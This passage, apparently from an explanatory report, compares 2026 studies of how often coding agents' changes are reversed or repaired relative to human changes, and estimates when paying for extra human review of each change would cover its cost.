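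Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used data from the same period but looked for reversals within 90 days. Kraishan found a reversal after 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11.5% of human changes and 14.5% of changes by Cognition's Devin. The other three agents were about level with people. Agents' changes were less likely than human changes to contain security warning signs, such as a password written into the code (2.9% against 4.6%).

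The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Codex had the lowest rate of reversals in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of confirmed repairs in the other. Kraishan looked for messages about reversals on the file that each change altered most, so some of the reversals may have concerned other work. People may also give agents easier tasks. Both studies cover changes from December 2024 to July 2025, well before the current models. Neither supports a general claim that AI-written code is much worse than human code.

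Neither study isolates the effect of dropping review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.4% of agents' changes had no recorded human review, but people may have looked at some of them without recording it, and automatic tests may have run on many. Acceptance by a project is also a weak sign of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes that projects had accepted from agents, and found that bugs were less common than poor coding practices but often severe.

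The repair rate is enough to apply the cost rule roughly. Of all the agent changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow for 30 days, 4.5% needed a confirmed repair. If an additional $25 review of each change would have caught 80% of those faults, it would have paid for itself wherever the average fault cost more than about $700. Many faults in open-source projects probably cost less than that, but many in banks and hospitals cost far more. The repair rate may well be lower for current models, which would raise the threshold.

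Few companies could do this calculation with their own figures. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they collect no figures on code review.
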